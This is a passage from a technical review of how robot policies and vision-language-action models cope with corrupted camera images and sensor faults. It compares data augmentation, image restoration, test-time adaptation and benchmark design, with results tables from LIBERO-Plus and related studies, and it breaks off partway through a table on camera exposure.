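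*Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to networks that predict a steering angle from a photograph of the road. Shen and colleagues altered the images with blur, noise, lens distortion and shifts in six colour channels, nine alterations in all. In each round of training, they found the strength of each alteration at which the network did worst and trained on images altered that much. The networks improved by up to 77% on seven ImageNet-C corruptions that were absent from training, including snow, fog and motion blur. But they scored the angles on recorded images, so a steering error never affected the next frame. They also added a branch to the network for handling blur and noise, and some of the gain may come from that branch.

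Yadgaroff and colleagues recorded 78 human runs through a video game as state vectors, added altered copies to the training data, and tested the agents on levels with a moved goal or extra obstacles. On average, agents trained with Gaussian noise succeeded 1.25 times as often as agents trained without augmentation, and agents trained with dropout of three continuous entries succeeded 1.26 times as often. Dropout on a map of nearby objects halved the success rate, probably because it can erase the obstacle that the recorded action steers around, which breaks the condition on the label. The averages include agents trained with up to three alterations each, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of any single one. Scaling had the highest ratio, 1.27, but the published settings multiply every reading by less than 0.001. This would nearly erase the readings, so it is presumably a misprint.

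### RobustVLA's losses and its choice of corruption

Guo and colleagues make the fullest case for this view with RobustVLA, a method for fine-tuning VLAs. They test 17 perturbations. Six are the image corruptions already described, from Gaussian noise to image shift. Five alter the robot's actions, three reword the instruction, and three change the environment by adding stray objects, varying the lighting or pushing the robot.

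Their main model is π0, which produces actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes the recorded actions A with a random sample ε, in a proportion set by τ between 0 and 1:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network v receives this mixture and the observation, and learns to predict the difference u = ε − A. After training, it can start from pure noise and move step by step to an action. The ordinary loss is

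L_clean = average of ‖v(A_τ, o) − u‖²

RobustVLA adds two terms. The first deals with corrupted inputs:

L_in = average of ‖v(A_τ, ω(o) + η) − u‖²

Here ω is one of the input perturbations, and η is a small adversarial change of at most 8 grey levels per pixel, chosen by gradient search to maximize the loss. The term's target is the expert's recorded action, so the term is data augmentation with an adversarial change added, although Guo and colleagues describe it as enforcing consistent actions across different versions of the input.

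The second term deals with faulty actions:

L_out = maximum over |δ| ≤ 0.03 of the average of ‖v(A′_τ, o) − (u − δ)‖²

A′_τ is the mixture built from A + δ instead of A. The network therefore also learns to reproduce slightly wrong actions, and the search selects the errors that the network currently fits worst. Guo and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, a standard way to stop a classifier from becoming overconfident. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three terms.

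It remains to choose ω at each training step. Picking at random spends much of the training on corruptions that the policy already handles. Guo and colleagues instead treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. At step n, their rule picks the perturbation i with the highest value of

r_i + α √(ln n / n_i)

r_i is the recent increase in loss that the perturbation caused, rescaled to a common range, n_i counts how often the rule has picked it, and α is 1. The first part favours harmful perturbations. The second favours neglected ones, in case they have become harmful since their last turn. After 1,000 steps, a perturbation with 10 picks gets a bonus of 0.83 and one with 40 picks gets 0.42. (The pseudocode in their appendix feeds the rule the loss with a minus sign, which would favour the least harmful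 perturbation. The main text has the sign that the method needs.)

### What the corrupted inputs contributed

The table gives success rates on LIBERO in percent. "Random choice" is π0 with randomly selected input perturbations and no other change. The next two columns each show RobustVLA with one part removed.

| | π0 | Random choice | No corrupted inputs | No bandit | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
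| Clean | 96.0 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 55.7 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Colour jitter | 61.7 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Rotation | 73.3 | 85.9 | 64.1 | 70.7 | 94.4 |
| Shift | 74.6 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
| Average of the six corruptions | 62.6 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 75.6 | 90.0 |
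| Average of all 17 perturbations | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

Training on corrupted inputs raised the average under image corruptions from 62.0% to 90.0%, with no change to the network and almost no loss on clean images. No published comparison between network structures gives as clear a result. Performance under rotation and shift also improved, although Chu and colleagues avoided these alterations. Presumably the arm and the table move along with the objects in a shifted image, so the image still shows where the hand is relative to its target.

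The results also count against the simplest form of the view, that training on a corruption is enough to make a policy robust to it. The policy trained on randomly chosen perturbations did worse than plain π0 under colour jitter, although colour jitter was among the perturbations it could draw from in training. Over all 17 perturbations it scored slightly below π0, and under confusingly worded instructions it fell from 79.2% to 56.7%. Guo and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to a few easy perturbations. The bandit helps with this, since removing it lowered performance on the image corruptions by 14 points.

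The same training also gave different results on a different network, OpenVLA. Its score rose from 0.8% to 60.9% under Gaussian noise and from 21.6% to 68.9% with dead pixels, but only from 22.3% to 26.6% under rotation and from 42.9% to 47.3% under shift. So the model still limits what the training can achieve. This supports the structural view only weakly, because OpenVLA and π0 also differ in what they learned before fine-tuning.

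The paper's headline gain of 12.6 points is over BYOVLA, a method that edits distracting regions out of the image before π0 receives it. The gain over π0 itself is 14.0 points. On a real robot arm with only 25 demonstrations per task, RobustVLA led π0 by 65.6 points, averaged over faults in all four categories. More demonstrations also help. On one task, π0 succeeded under these faults 37.5% of the time with 25 demonstrations and 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA went from 92.5% to 95.0%. More data can therefore provide some of the robustness, but in this case four times as many demonstrations still left π0 27.5 points below what augmentation achieved with 25.

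### Augmentation against better features

RobustVLA's tests hold the pretrained model fixed. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) varies both the training and the visual features. La-JEPA is a small robot policy that uses V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video encoder, to process its images. During training, 70% of the image sequences may undergo random changes: shifts in brightness, contrast and colour, small rotations, and one of Gaussian blur, motion blur or fog. The changes don't include pixel noise or cutout.

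Removing this augmentation lowered success from 79.5% to 66.5% on LIBERO-Plus. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, it lowered success from 33.1% to 18.0% when the scenes had added clutter and new textures. In familiar scenes, success fell by only 2.4 points on each benchmark. The drops of 13.0 and 15.1 points are much larger than the variation between training runs, which was 0.4 points on LIBERO-Plus and 2.2 points in RoboTwin's cluttered scenes.

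Clémente and colleagues also replaced the V-JEPA features with those of a video generator's image compressor. Their results on LIBERO-Plus combine into a small table, in which "robustness training" means augmentation, light fine-tuning of the encoder and random removal of whole inputs:

| | V-JEPA features | Compressor features |
|---|---|---|
| With robustness training | 79.5 | 68.9 |
| Without it | 67.3 | 36.1 |

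Robustness training added 12 points to the policy with the better features and 33 to the other. The better features added 31 points without the training and 11 with it. Their benefits partly overlap, so a laboratory that already has one gains less from the other. In the cluttered RoboTwin scenes, the features mattered more than augmentation. Replacing them reduced performance by 28 points, while removing augmentation reduced it by 15.

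This comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because the two encoders also learned from different tasks and data. Clémente and colleagues document another flaw in the LIBERO-Plus scores. In 8,493 of the benchmark's 10,030 test cases, its software appends the perturbation's settings to the robot's instruction, so an instruction to pick up a bowl may also include "light 1". The smallest La-JEPA policy scored 6.3 points higher with correct instructions, so the table partly measures sensitivity to garbled text.

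### A case where noise did not help

In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) train diffusion policies on a mixture of good and mediocre robot data. They use the mediocre data only at certain stages of denoising, where the recorded actions are hard to tell from good ones. In a side experiment, they tried to hide differences between the observations in the same way, by adding noise to the images and joint readings in half of the training samples. This did not appear to help a real robot clear objects from a table into a drawer.

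After training with noise, the robot acted on observations without added noise, so the experiment was not a test of robustness. However, a software error did corrupt the camera images in the table-clearing task. They arrived at 128 × 128 pixels and were enlarged to 224 × 224, which made them less sharp than the training images. Training with noise did not visibly protect against this.

The result may be due to Wei and colleagues giving the network the noise level of each observation, which ordinary augmentation does not do. With that information, a network can learn to process noisy and clean images differently, and at test time the images were labeled as clean. Without it, the network has to learn a single way of processing that works for both. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, since it had only 20 attempts per policy.

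### Does the training carry over to new corruptions?

Fu and colleagues object that a policy trained on simulated disturbances may merely memorise them. RobustVLA's scores don't show whether this happened, because it was tested on the same image corruptions it was trained on. A real camera will eventually produce a corruption that was not in the training.

The most careful study of this question concerns image classifiers. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie first ran a simple experiment on small photographs. They trained one classifier with shifted copies of each image laid over one another, and others with different alterations, then tested them all on motion blur, which none had trained on. Those trained on shifts, shears or rotations made far fewer errors than a classifier trained without augmentation,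 while those trained on colour changes did no better. The explanation is that overlaid shifted copies of an image look like blur. Excluding a corruption from training by name therefore doesn't guarantee that it is new to the network.

To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues passed images through a trained classifier and recorded how an alteration t changed the features in its last hidden layer, on average over many images. Call this average change f(t). The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption c is then

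d = minimum over sampled alterations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Using the minimum means that a scheme counts as close if even one of its samples resembles the corruption, however different the rest are. Mintun and colleagues justified this with a classifier trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Its error under impulse noise stayed low until hardly any of the training images contained impulse noise, so a few similar examples were enough to keep the error low.

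Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance correlated with a lower error for corruptions in all four groups of the standard benchmark. The exception was brightness, where errors were low under every scheme. Mintun and colleagues then built a new set of corruptions deliberately far from the standard ones. Augmentation schemes that had done well on the old benchmark did much worse on the new one, though some still beat a classifier trained without augmentation. These networks therefore generalise to corruptions that look similar, and much less to others, so "memorising" is too strong a word for what they do.

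Training on one corruption can even make a model perform worse under another. Yin and colleagues' classifier, for example, did worse in real fog after training on fog-like noise. In Guo and colleagues' study, the policy trained on random perturbations shows a partly similar pattern, as it improved greatly under noise and dead pixels but got worse under colour jitter. However, it also lost 5 points under blur, even though blur, like noise, mainly affects fine detail.

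For policies acting in closed loop, there is some evidence of carry-over, and most of it fits the similarity account:

- La-JEPA's augmentation rotates images by a few degrees, which roughly imitates a tilted camera. In an early version with light fine-tuning of the encoder, adding augmentation raised success with moved cameras from 43.9% to 72.5%. A moved camera also reveals new surfaces, which a rotated image does not, so this is real generalisation to something related.
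- Under LIBERO-Plus's sensor faults, the same change raised success from 73.3% to 83.6%. This is weaker evidence, since the benchmark's corruptions include Gaussian blur, motion blur and fog, and so does the augmentation.
- The gain of 15 points in cluttered RoboTwin scenes is harder to explain by similarity, as the augmentation added neither objects nor textures.
- RobustVLA without corrupted inputs trained only on clean images and altered actions. Guo and colleagues point to its improvement with dead pixels, from 20.8% to 40.8%, as a sign that one kind of robustness supports another. But it did 8 to 11 points worse than π0 under colour jitter, rotation and shift, and its average under image corruptions did not improve.
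- The unfamiliar perturbation that Guo and colleagues name is a push on the robot, where success rose from 37.1% to 40.8%. That is a small gain, and a push is not a fault in the observation.

Robustness to a corruption seems to carry over more reliably to stronger versions of it. RobustVLA's lead over π0 grew with the noise level and reached 74.7 points when the noise was 35% of the pixel range. The main test used 27%, and if training did too, the policy coped with stronger noise than it had seen.

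None of these studies trained a policy on, say, noise, blur and brightness shifts and then tested it in closed loop with cutout. Cutout removes whole objects and resembles none of the other three, so if the similarity account is right, training on them should hardly help.

### An experiment to separate the two views

Most of the evidence that network structure affects robustness comes from policies that were also trained differently, and most of the evidence for augmentation comes from a single network. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary structure and augmentation independently and test on a family of corruptions absent from the training data.

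StableVLA's filter would be convenient to test because it replaces one small part of a larger model. The tester would train two versions of a policy, one with the filter and one with an ordinary projector, on each of six datasets: clean images only, images with all four families of corruption (cutout, brightness, noise and blur), and four sets that each leave out one family. Everything else would have to match, including the demonstrations, the number of training steps and any pretraining of the new part. Five random starts for each pairing of version and dataset would make 60 training runs, which is feasible for a small policy. Testing each run on 200 episodes per corruption would give 1,000 episodes per corruption for each pairing. The difference between two success rates near 50% would then have an uncertainty of about 2 points, before counting the variation between random starts.

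If structure decides robustness, the policy with the filter should still outperform the one without it on the corruption family left out of training, whatever else they trained on. If training decides it, the two should perform almost equally on a family once both have trained on it, and success on a family left out should depend on how closely it resembles the families used in training. The tester could measure that resemblance beforehand with Mintun and colleagues' distance measure, using the policy's own vision encoder.

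La-JEPA provides some evidence for an outcome between the two. When both policies had robustness training, the advantage of its better features shrank from 31 points to 11. Since that training included several of the corruptions in the test, the advantage might shrink less on a family of corruptions that neither policy had seen.

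## The view that observations should be repaired first

Changing a network's structure or its training data changes the policy. On a third view, the policy π stays fixed and a restorer R processes each observation first, so the agent takes the action π(R(T(o))) instead of π(T(o)). If R undoes the corruption T, the policy receives the kind of observation it was trained on. This approach is appealing largely for practical reasons, because retraining a VLA with billions of parameters is expensive, while a restorer can be small and could in principle serve several policies.

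### The Corruption Restoration Transformer

In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) built a restorer called the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT). It cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through transformer layers, where each patch can draw on the others. It then reassembles the lists into an image. Each list also includes pixels from neighbouring patches, a position code records where the patch lies, and modified attention gives more weight to local texture. The team enlarged the original design, which handled 64 × 64 images, for 360 × 360 frames from LIBERO and 480 × 480 frames from Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated arm tasks.

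Training pits the restorer G against a second transformer, the discriminator D, which learns to tell clean frames from restored ones. For a clean frame x and its corrupted version x′, G minimises

L = 10·‖x − G(x′)‖₁ + (1 − SSIM(x, G(x′))) + 0.05·L_adv

The first term is the absolute difference between pixels. SSIM measures similarity in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. L_adv, the adversarial term, falls as D becomes more likely to classify the restored frame as real. It penalises the blur that pixel losses alone tend to produce, because blurring an edge reduces the expected pixel error when the edge's exact position is uncertain.

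For clean frames, Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues ran the VLAs themselves and kept one successful run of each task. They then corrupted the frames in five ways:

- a black square in the centre
- Gaussian noise with σ = 0.20, just above ImageNet-C's severity 3
- black horizontal lines over 20% of the image
- the same lines over 50% of it
- blurred, semi-transparent circles that imitate water drops

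They trained one restorer for LIBERO-10 and another for Meta-World, and tested both on the same tasks and the same five corruptions. The results therefore cannot show how CRT handles a corruption it has not seen. The figures are success rates in percent:

| | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | With CRT | SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | With CRT | SmolVLA, Meta-World | With CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 | 58.0 | 47.0 |
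| Centre square | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 | 27.6 | 34.6 |
| Lines, 20% | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 | 20.0 | 41.4 |
| Lines, 50% | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 | 20.6 | 32.2 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 | 40.0 | 43.3 |

The largest gain, from 2% to 87%, came on images half covered by lines, which should be the easiest to repair. Most hidden rows are close to visible ones, so a network can fill the gaps by interpolation. Interpolation doesn't explain the result for the centre square as easily, because the surrounding image doesn't determine what is under the square. But CRT had trained on the same scenes used in the test, and may have learned what usually lies in the middle of them.

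Under noise, π0.5 succeeded 87% of the time without restoration and 79% with it, yet Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this result among the recoveries. The LIBERO figures look like rates out of 100 attempts, in which case the difference could be chance. Either way, a policy that already tolerates a corruption has little to gain from repair.

SmolVLA's results are much less encouraging. Restoration lowered its scores by 10 or 11 points on clean images, and on LIBERO-10 it also lowered them under noise and the centre square. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller VLAs are less robust to the slight changes that reconstruction introduces, which are in effect a mild corruption.

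CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds to run, compared with hundreds for a typical VLA. This delay is acceptable if the robot restores an image only when the VLA plans its next actions. A controller that used a fresh image 20 times a second would have only 50 milliseconds to restore each image and compute an action.

### Leaving clean images alone

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues propose restoring images only when the system detects a corruption, to avoid the loss on clean images. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, tested such a switch with a much simpler restorer. Faults in their benchmark start partway through a task, and in this test the fault combined noise with black patches over 8% or 16% of the image. Their software, which needs no training, estimates the noise level and looks for solid black rectangles. If it finds either fault, it fills any rectangles from their surroundings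 and smooths the rest of the image.

Over 300 cases, this raised the success rate of a VLA called X-VLA under the fault from 40.7% to 47.7%, compared with 67.0% when no fault occurred. Filtering every image did about as well and did not measurably reduce success when there was no fault. A detector is therefore useful mainly when the restorer does harm, as CRT did with SmolVLA. The simple filter was not especially fast, taking about 49 milliseconds for two corrupted images.

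Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, dealt with the problem in the restorer's design. Their network, ACO-MoE, predicts a correction and adds it to the image:

x̂ = clip(x′ + tanh(Δ), −1, 1)

Pixels here run from −1 to 1, and a correction Δ of zero leaves the image unchanged. In the version for a real robot, one training image in ten was clean, so the network could learn when to make no correction. On clean frames, the network changed π0.5's predicted joint angles by an average of 0.015 degrees, compared with a difference of 0.65 degrees between two random samples from π0.5 on the same frame.

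### A real arm in a dark room

ACO-MoE also provides the best evidence that repair can work outside a simulator. A shared encoder summarises each image, a router picks one of seven decoders, and that decoder computes the correction. Fang and colleagues trained it on seven artificial corruptions of frames from 193 robot demonstrations. They had fine-tuned π0.5 on the same demonstrations and then kept it fixed. The robot had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster:

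| Successes, both tasks | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Motion blur | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

In the blurred trials without repair, the arm often reached the object but failed to grasp it, repeatedly opening and closing its gripper. Repairing both camera images took 1.3 milliseconds on a graphics card, about 1% of the time π0.5 takes to make a prediction.

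Fang and colleagues chose these two conditions because π0.5 performed poorly under them. Rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression changed its prediction error on recorded frames by at most 8%, even at full strength. With artificial darkening alone, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts without any help.

The dark-room experiment is a modest test of transfer. Fang and colleagues physically dimmed the lights, which reduced the images to 12% to 15% of their normal average brightness, whereas the strongest darkening in training left 20%. Other evidence of transfer is weaker. Although ACO-MoE had trained on artificial JPEG artefacts, it improved heavily compressed camera video by less than 1 decibel.

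In simulation, Fang and colleagues tested repair on six corruptions that were absent from training, including defocus blur, frost and an opaque patch. With repair, the agents, which were trained with reinforcement learning, kept 70% to 97% of their return on clean observations. They report no scores without repair for these six corruptions, so the benefit of repair is unknown. The benefit can be small even for a corruption the network was trained on. Under constant motion blur in simulation, repair raised the average return only from 557 to 569.

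In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, Li, Xiao and colleagues object to restoring images first because restoration models optimise pixels. A perfectly restored tabletop is of little use if the cup's handle is still blurred. Fang and colleagues respond by giving errors on the gripper and the task objects five times the weight of errors elsewhere. Under stronger blur, the agent placed the cup in 19 of 20 attempts with this version, compared with 0 of 10 without repair. But it also succeeded in 8 of 10 with a restorer of the same size that lacked the extra weight, so the weighting may have added little.

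Neither Fang and colleagues nor Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested fine-tuning π0.5 on the corrupted frames as an alternative to repair. That comparison would show whether repair works better than augmentation with the same data.

### Memory in place of missing numbers

Repairing a state vector often means estimating a missing reading. Suppose readings arrive 20 times per second, and the last one showed a joint at 0.50 radians, turning at 0.4 radians per second. After three missing readings, a good estimate of the joint's position is 0.56 radians. Repeating the last value gives 0.50, and filling with zero gives 0.

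*MEMBOT* trains a network to make such estimates, in a module separate from the policy. When a whole observation is missing, the software replaces it with zeros. An encoder processes the observation, a memory module combines the result with its hidden state, and the policy acts on the estimate that comes out, called the belief. In the simpler of two versions, the hidden state follows

h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t−1) + W_o o_t + b)

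When o_t is zero, the middle term disappears and the memory updates only from its own past values. Pretraining on demonstrations minimises the sum of a behaviour-cloning loss and a reconstruction loss. The reconstruction loss is lower when a decoder can recover the observation from the belief.

This pretraining is mainly imitation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both the policy and the memory for 100,000 steps on each task, with a cloning update every two gradient steps. All the published success rates come after that stage, so none of them measures a purely imitative agent. They are in percent, for three Meta-World tasks:

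| | All observations | 80% arrive | 50% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate, MEMBOT | 95.0 | 45.0 | 9.0 |
| Slide a plate, no memory | 46.2 | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| Press a handle, MEMBOT | 82.0 | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| Press a handle, no memory | 39.3 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| Close a drawer, MEMBOT | 54.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Close a drawer, no memory | 63.5 | 54.5 | 37.3 |

According to its abstract, MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance when half the observations arrive. That holds only for the drawer task. On the other two tasks it lost over 90% of its success, although independent losses at this rate last only two steps on average. When 80% of observations arrived, memory helped with pressing the handle, where MEMBOT kept 76% of its success, against 52% without memory. Memory made little difference to sliding the plate, where MEMBOT kept about half its success.

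It is also doubtful that learning to reconstruct the state caused the gains. In the version that uses an LSTM for memory, removing the reconstruction loss changed success by less than 2 points.

### Adapting after the fault appears

A restorer has to be ready before the fault occurs. An agent could instead adjust itself to whatever its camera delivers once it is at work. In 2021, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, in *ROBUSTNAV*, tested this on simulated robots that had learned by reinforcement to navigate to a given point. The robots got about 166,000 steps in the corrupted environment, with no reward to learn from. They practised a substitute task that needs no labels, either predicting which action came between two frames or predicting how far the software had rotated an image. The table gives success rates in percent:

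| | Clean | Defocus blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 98.8 | 75.9 | 82.1 | 33.6 |
| Action prediction, before adapting | 98.5 | 83.4 | 72.7 | 20.4 |
| Action prediction, after adapting | 37.3 | 41.0 | 57.9 | 14.2 |
| Rotation prediction, before adapting | 98.7 | 32.2 | 67.1 | 23.5 |
| Rotation prediction, after adapting | 94.6 | 79.2 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Adapting with a reward | | 97.2 | 96.5 | 91.8 |

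Adapting the ordinary agent by rotation prediction nearly doubled its success under spatter, which imitates dirt or drops on the lens, but made it perform worse under a cracked lens. Adapting by action prediction worsened performance in every condition, even on clean images. Improving at a substitute task can evidently damage the skill that matters, and without a reward the agent cannot detect the damage. Adapting with a reward recovered most of the lost performance, but a robot operating on its own seldom has one.

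Newer methods such as SALT, by Lee and colleagues, do better. SALT adapts a VLA while the task is running, without information about the type of fault or when it began. Averaged over four kinds of blur and fog, it raised success on LIBERO-10 from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7. Success on clean observations stayed within one point of its original level. The improved rates are still well below the 71.5% and 81.5% that the two models reach on clean observations.

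However, a method can improve success under corruption without repairing the corruption's effects. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) adapts agents that plan with a learned world model. Adaptation raised their success rate under blur by 27.0 points, from 42.5% to 69.5%, but it also raised success under their training conditions by 25.2 points, so most of the gain under blur was probably unrelated to blur.

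### What repair cannot recover

A restorer that receives one corrupted frame cannot recover what the frame no longer contains. If S is the true state of the world, then

I(S; R(T(o))) ≤ I(S; T(o))

where I is mutual information, as in StableVLA's filter. Processing an observation never increases what it reveals about the world. The restorer can only contribute what it learned in training about how scenes usually look. Where clipping or cutout has erased part of the image, its output is therefore a guess.

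The guess can be dangerous because it looks real. Suppose a cutout hides a cube that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A pixel loss favours a compromise, such as a faint cube in both places. An adversarial loss penalises faint cubes, since real frames have none, and pushes the restorer to paint one solid cube, which will be in the wrong place half the time. The policy then reaches for the painted cube as it would for a real one. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues give the adversarial term a low weight of 0.05 to keep the output tied to the actual content. This limits invention where some of that content is still visible, but not under a black square, where none is.

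Combining several frames can recover information that a single frame lacks. *RawVLA* (2026) repairs a robot's images from raw sensor data. In extremely low light, using six frames instead of one raised image quality from 18.9 to 22.0 decibels, equivalent to halving the mean squared error. If independent noise had been the only problem, six frames would have cut the error to a sixth.

A constant offset in a joint sensor is harder to repair. A reading of 1.65 radians could come from a correct sensor on a joint at 1.65 or from a sensor that reads 0.05 too high on a joint at 1.60. More readings don't help, because each contains the same error and the joint's movement still looks normal. To find the offset, the robot needs a second source of information, such as a camera that can see the arm or a mechanical stop at a known angle.

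## The view that artificial corruptions misjudge deployment

Structure, augmentation and repair are competing approaches, but all are tested on artificially corrupted images. Critics argue that such tests don't measure what goes wrong on a real robot. They say that moved cameras and unfamiliar starting positions do more damage than degraded images, that real cameras correct some faults before the policy receives an image, and that real faults tend to occur together.

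### Moved cameras and new starting poses

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variants of LIBERO's 40 tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change. The last column gives success rates in percent for OpenVLA-OFT. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts at the original tasks.

| Kind of change | What varies | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Background | textures of the room and the work surface | 93.3 |
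| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 88.7 |
| Instruction | wording | 79.5 |
| Sensor noise | four kinds of blur, and fog | 75.8 |
| Layout | extra objects, or a displaced target | 74.2 |
| Camera | distance, position and angle of the scene camera | 56.4 |
| Starting pose | the arm's joint angles at the start | 31.9 |

The "sensor noise" category consists of blur (motion, Gaussian, zoom and glass) and fog, not noise in the usual sense. A high score in this category therefore doesn't show that a policy tolerates random pixel errors, missing pixels or a brightness shift. It is also the only category that alters the images without changing the scene or the camera. None of the seven categories corrupts the robot's reported pose, but LIBERO-RIG does.

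OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by 21 points with sensor noise, 41 with a moved camera and 65 with a new starting pose. Corrupting the images cannot reveal the weakness to new starting poses, because a new pose changes the world.

Many newer policies are more robust overall but keep the same weak points. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested a VLA called ABot-M0, which they had trained on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy that learns to predict future video as well as actions, and compares it with 13 others. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested their own small policy, w²VLA. All figures are success rates in percent:

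| | Original tasks | Lighting | Sensor noise | Camera | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 (Ma and colleagues) | 96.8 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| π0.5 (*ΔWAM*) | 96.9 | 96.9 | 89.7 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| X-VLA (*ΔWAM*) | 98.1 | 88.2 | 62.7 | 23.4 | 89.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 60.9 | 96.2 |
| w²VLA (Tsagkas and colleagues) | 88.6 | 87.0 | 88.1 | 9.8 | 59.9 |

The result for cameras is the more consistent one. All 14 policies in *ΔWAM*'s comparison did worse with a moved camera than under sensor noise, and so did all six that it tested on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a two-armed benchmark with the same seven categories. But four of the 14, including X-VLA, coped better with a new starting pose than with sensor noise. (ΔWAM's own scores need some caution. Weighted by the number of tasks in each category, they average about 83%, while the published total is 87.8%.)

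w²VLA shows how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be. It lost half a point under sensor noise and 78.8 points when the camera moved. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the policy receives a map of where the target lies in the image and learns which arm movement goes with each place on the map. That relation holds only for the training camera's position. The noise result flatters the policy, though, because in this test the map came from the simulator's own record of the objects, which blur cannot affect.

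The results of these comparisons depend on the strength of each change, and there is no common scale for a blurred image and a moved camera. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but their scene camera can move to twice its original distance or swing up to 75° around the scene. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) widened the range of simulated camera positions from 2.5 to 7.5 centimetres either way, and the loss of success at new positions roughly doubled. A benchmark with smaller camera movements and stronger blur could reverse the order. Ma and colleagues also warn that the categories differ in difficulty, and they ran each variant only once.

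The scores can also be unstable. *ΔWAM* lists two sets of results for the policy π0, the second from a rerun. With a moved camera, the success rate is 13.8% in the first set and 61.0% in the second. From a new starting pose, it is 6.0% and 40.8%. Under sensor noise, the two sets differ by about one percentage point.

Even a reliable ranking of faults by the damage they do would not show how often each one occurs. If OpenVLA-OFT worked with a moved camera on 1% of days and a blurred image on 10%, the moved camera would lower its average success rate by 0.4 points and the blur by 2.1 points. LIBERO-Plus does not include such frequencies, which would differ between a factory cell with a bolted camera and a kitchen.

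Better training data can also remove much of the damage. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories with varied objects, textures, cameras, lighting, wording and image quality. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5°. From new starting poses, the one category missing from the new data, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

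### What a wrist camera adds

LIBERO-Plus moves only the camera that watches the scene. Many policies also use a wrist camera, which moves with the gripper and shows the object up close. Its view of the gripper approaching a bowl looks much the same wherever the scene camera is placed.

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. It did almost as well as the two-camera version on the original tasks, at 95.3% against 97.1%, but much worse under most changes to the scene view:

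| | Lighting | Sensor noise | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wrist camera | 88.7 | 75.8 | 56.4 |
| Without wrist camera | 76.8 | 49.9 | 10.4 |

The two-camera version used published weights, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. A cruder test by Fei and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the scene view with black frames and left the wrist view unchanged, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. With both views black, success fell almost to zero.

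The wrist camera helps under "sensor noise" too, because the benchmark's blur and fog leave its view clean.

### Cameras that compensate

A lighting test in a simulator, or a brightness shift in software, changes the image the policy receives. But a real camera usually has automatic exposure, so when the room gets darker, it collects light for longer or amplifies the signal until the image is about as bright as before.

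Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured how much of a change in room light reaches the policies. The four policies (ACT, SmolVLA, a diffusion policy and π0.5) had trained on the same 50 demonstrations of a low-cost arm putting a green ball in a basket. Each policy made ten attempts in normal light and ten more the next day, with the lamps off and the windows partly covered.

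| | Training recordings | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the workspace (lux) | about 500 | 519 | 45 |
| Front camera, mean brightness (0–255) | 158 | 161 | 156 |
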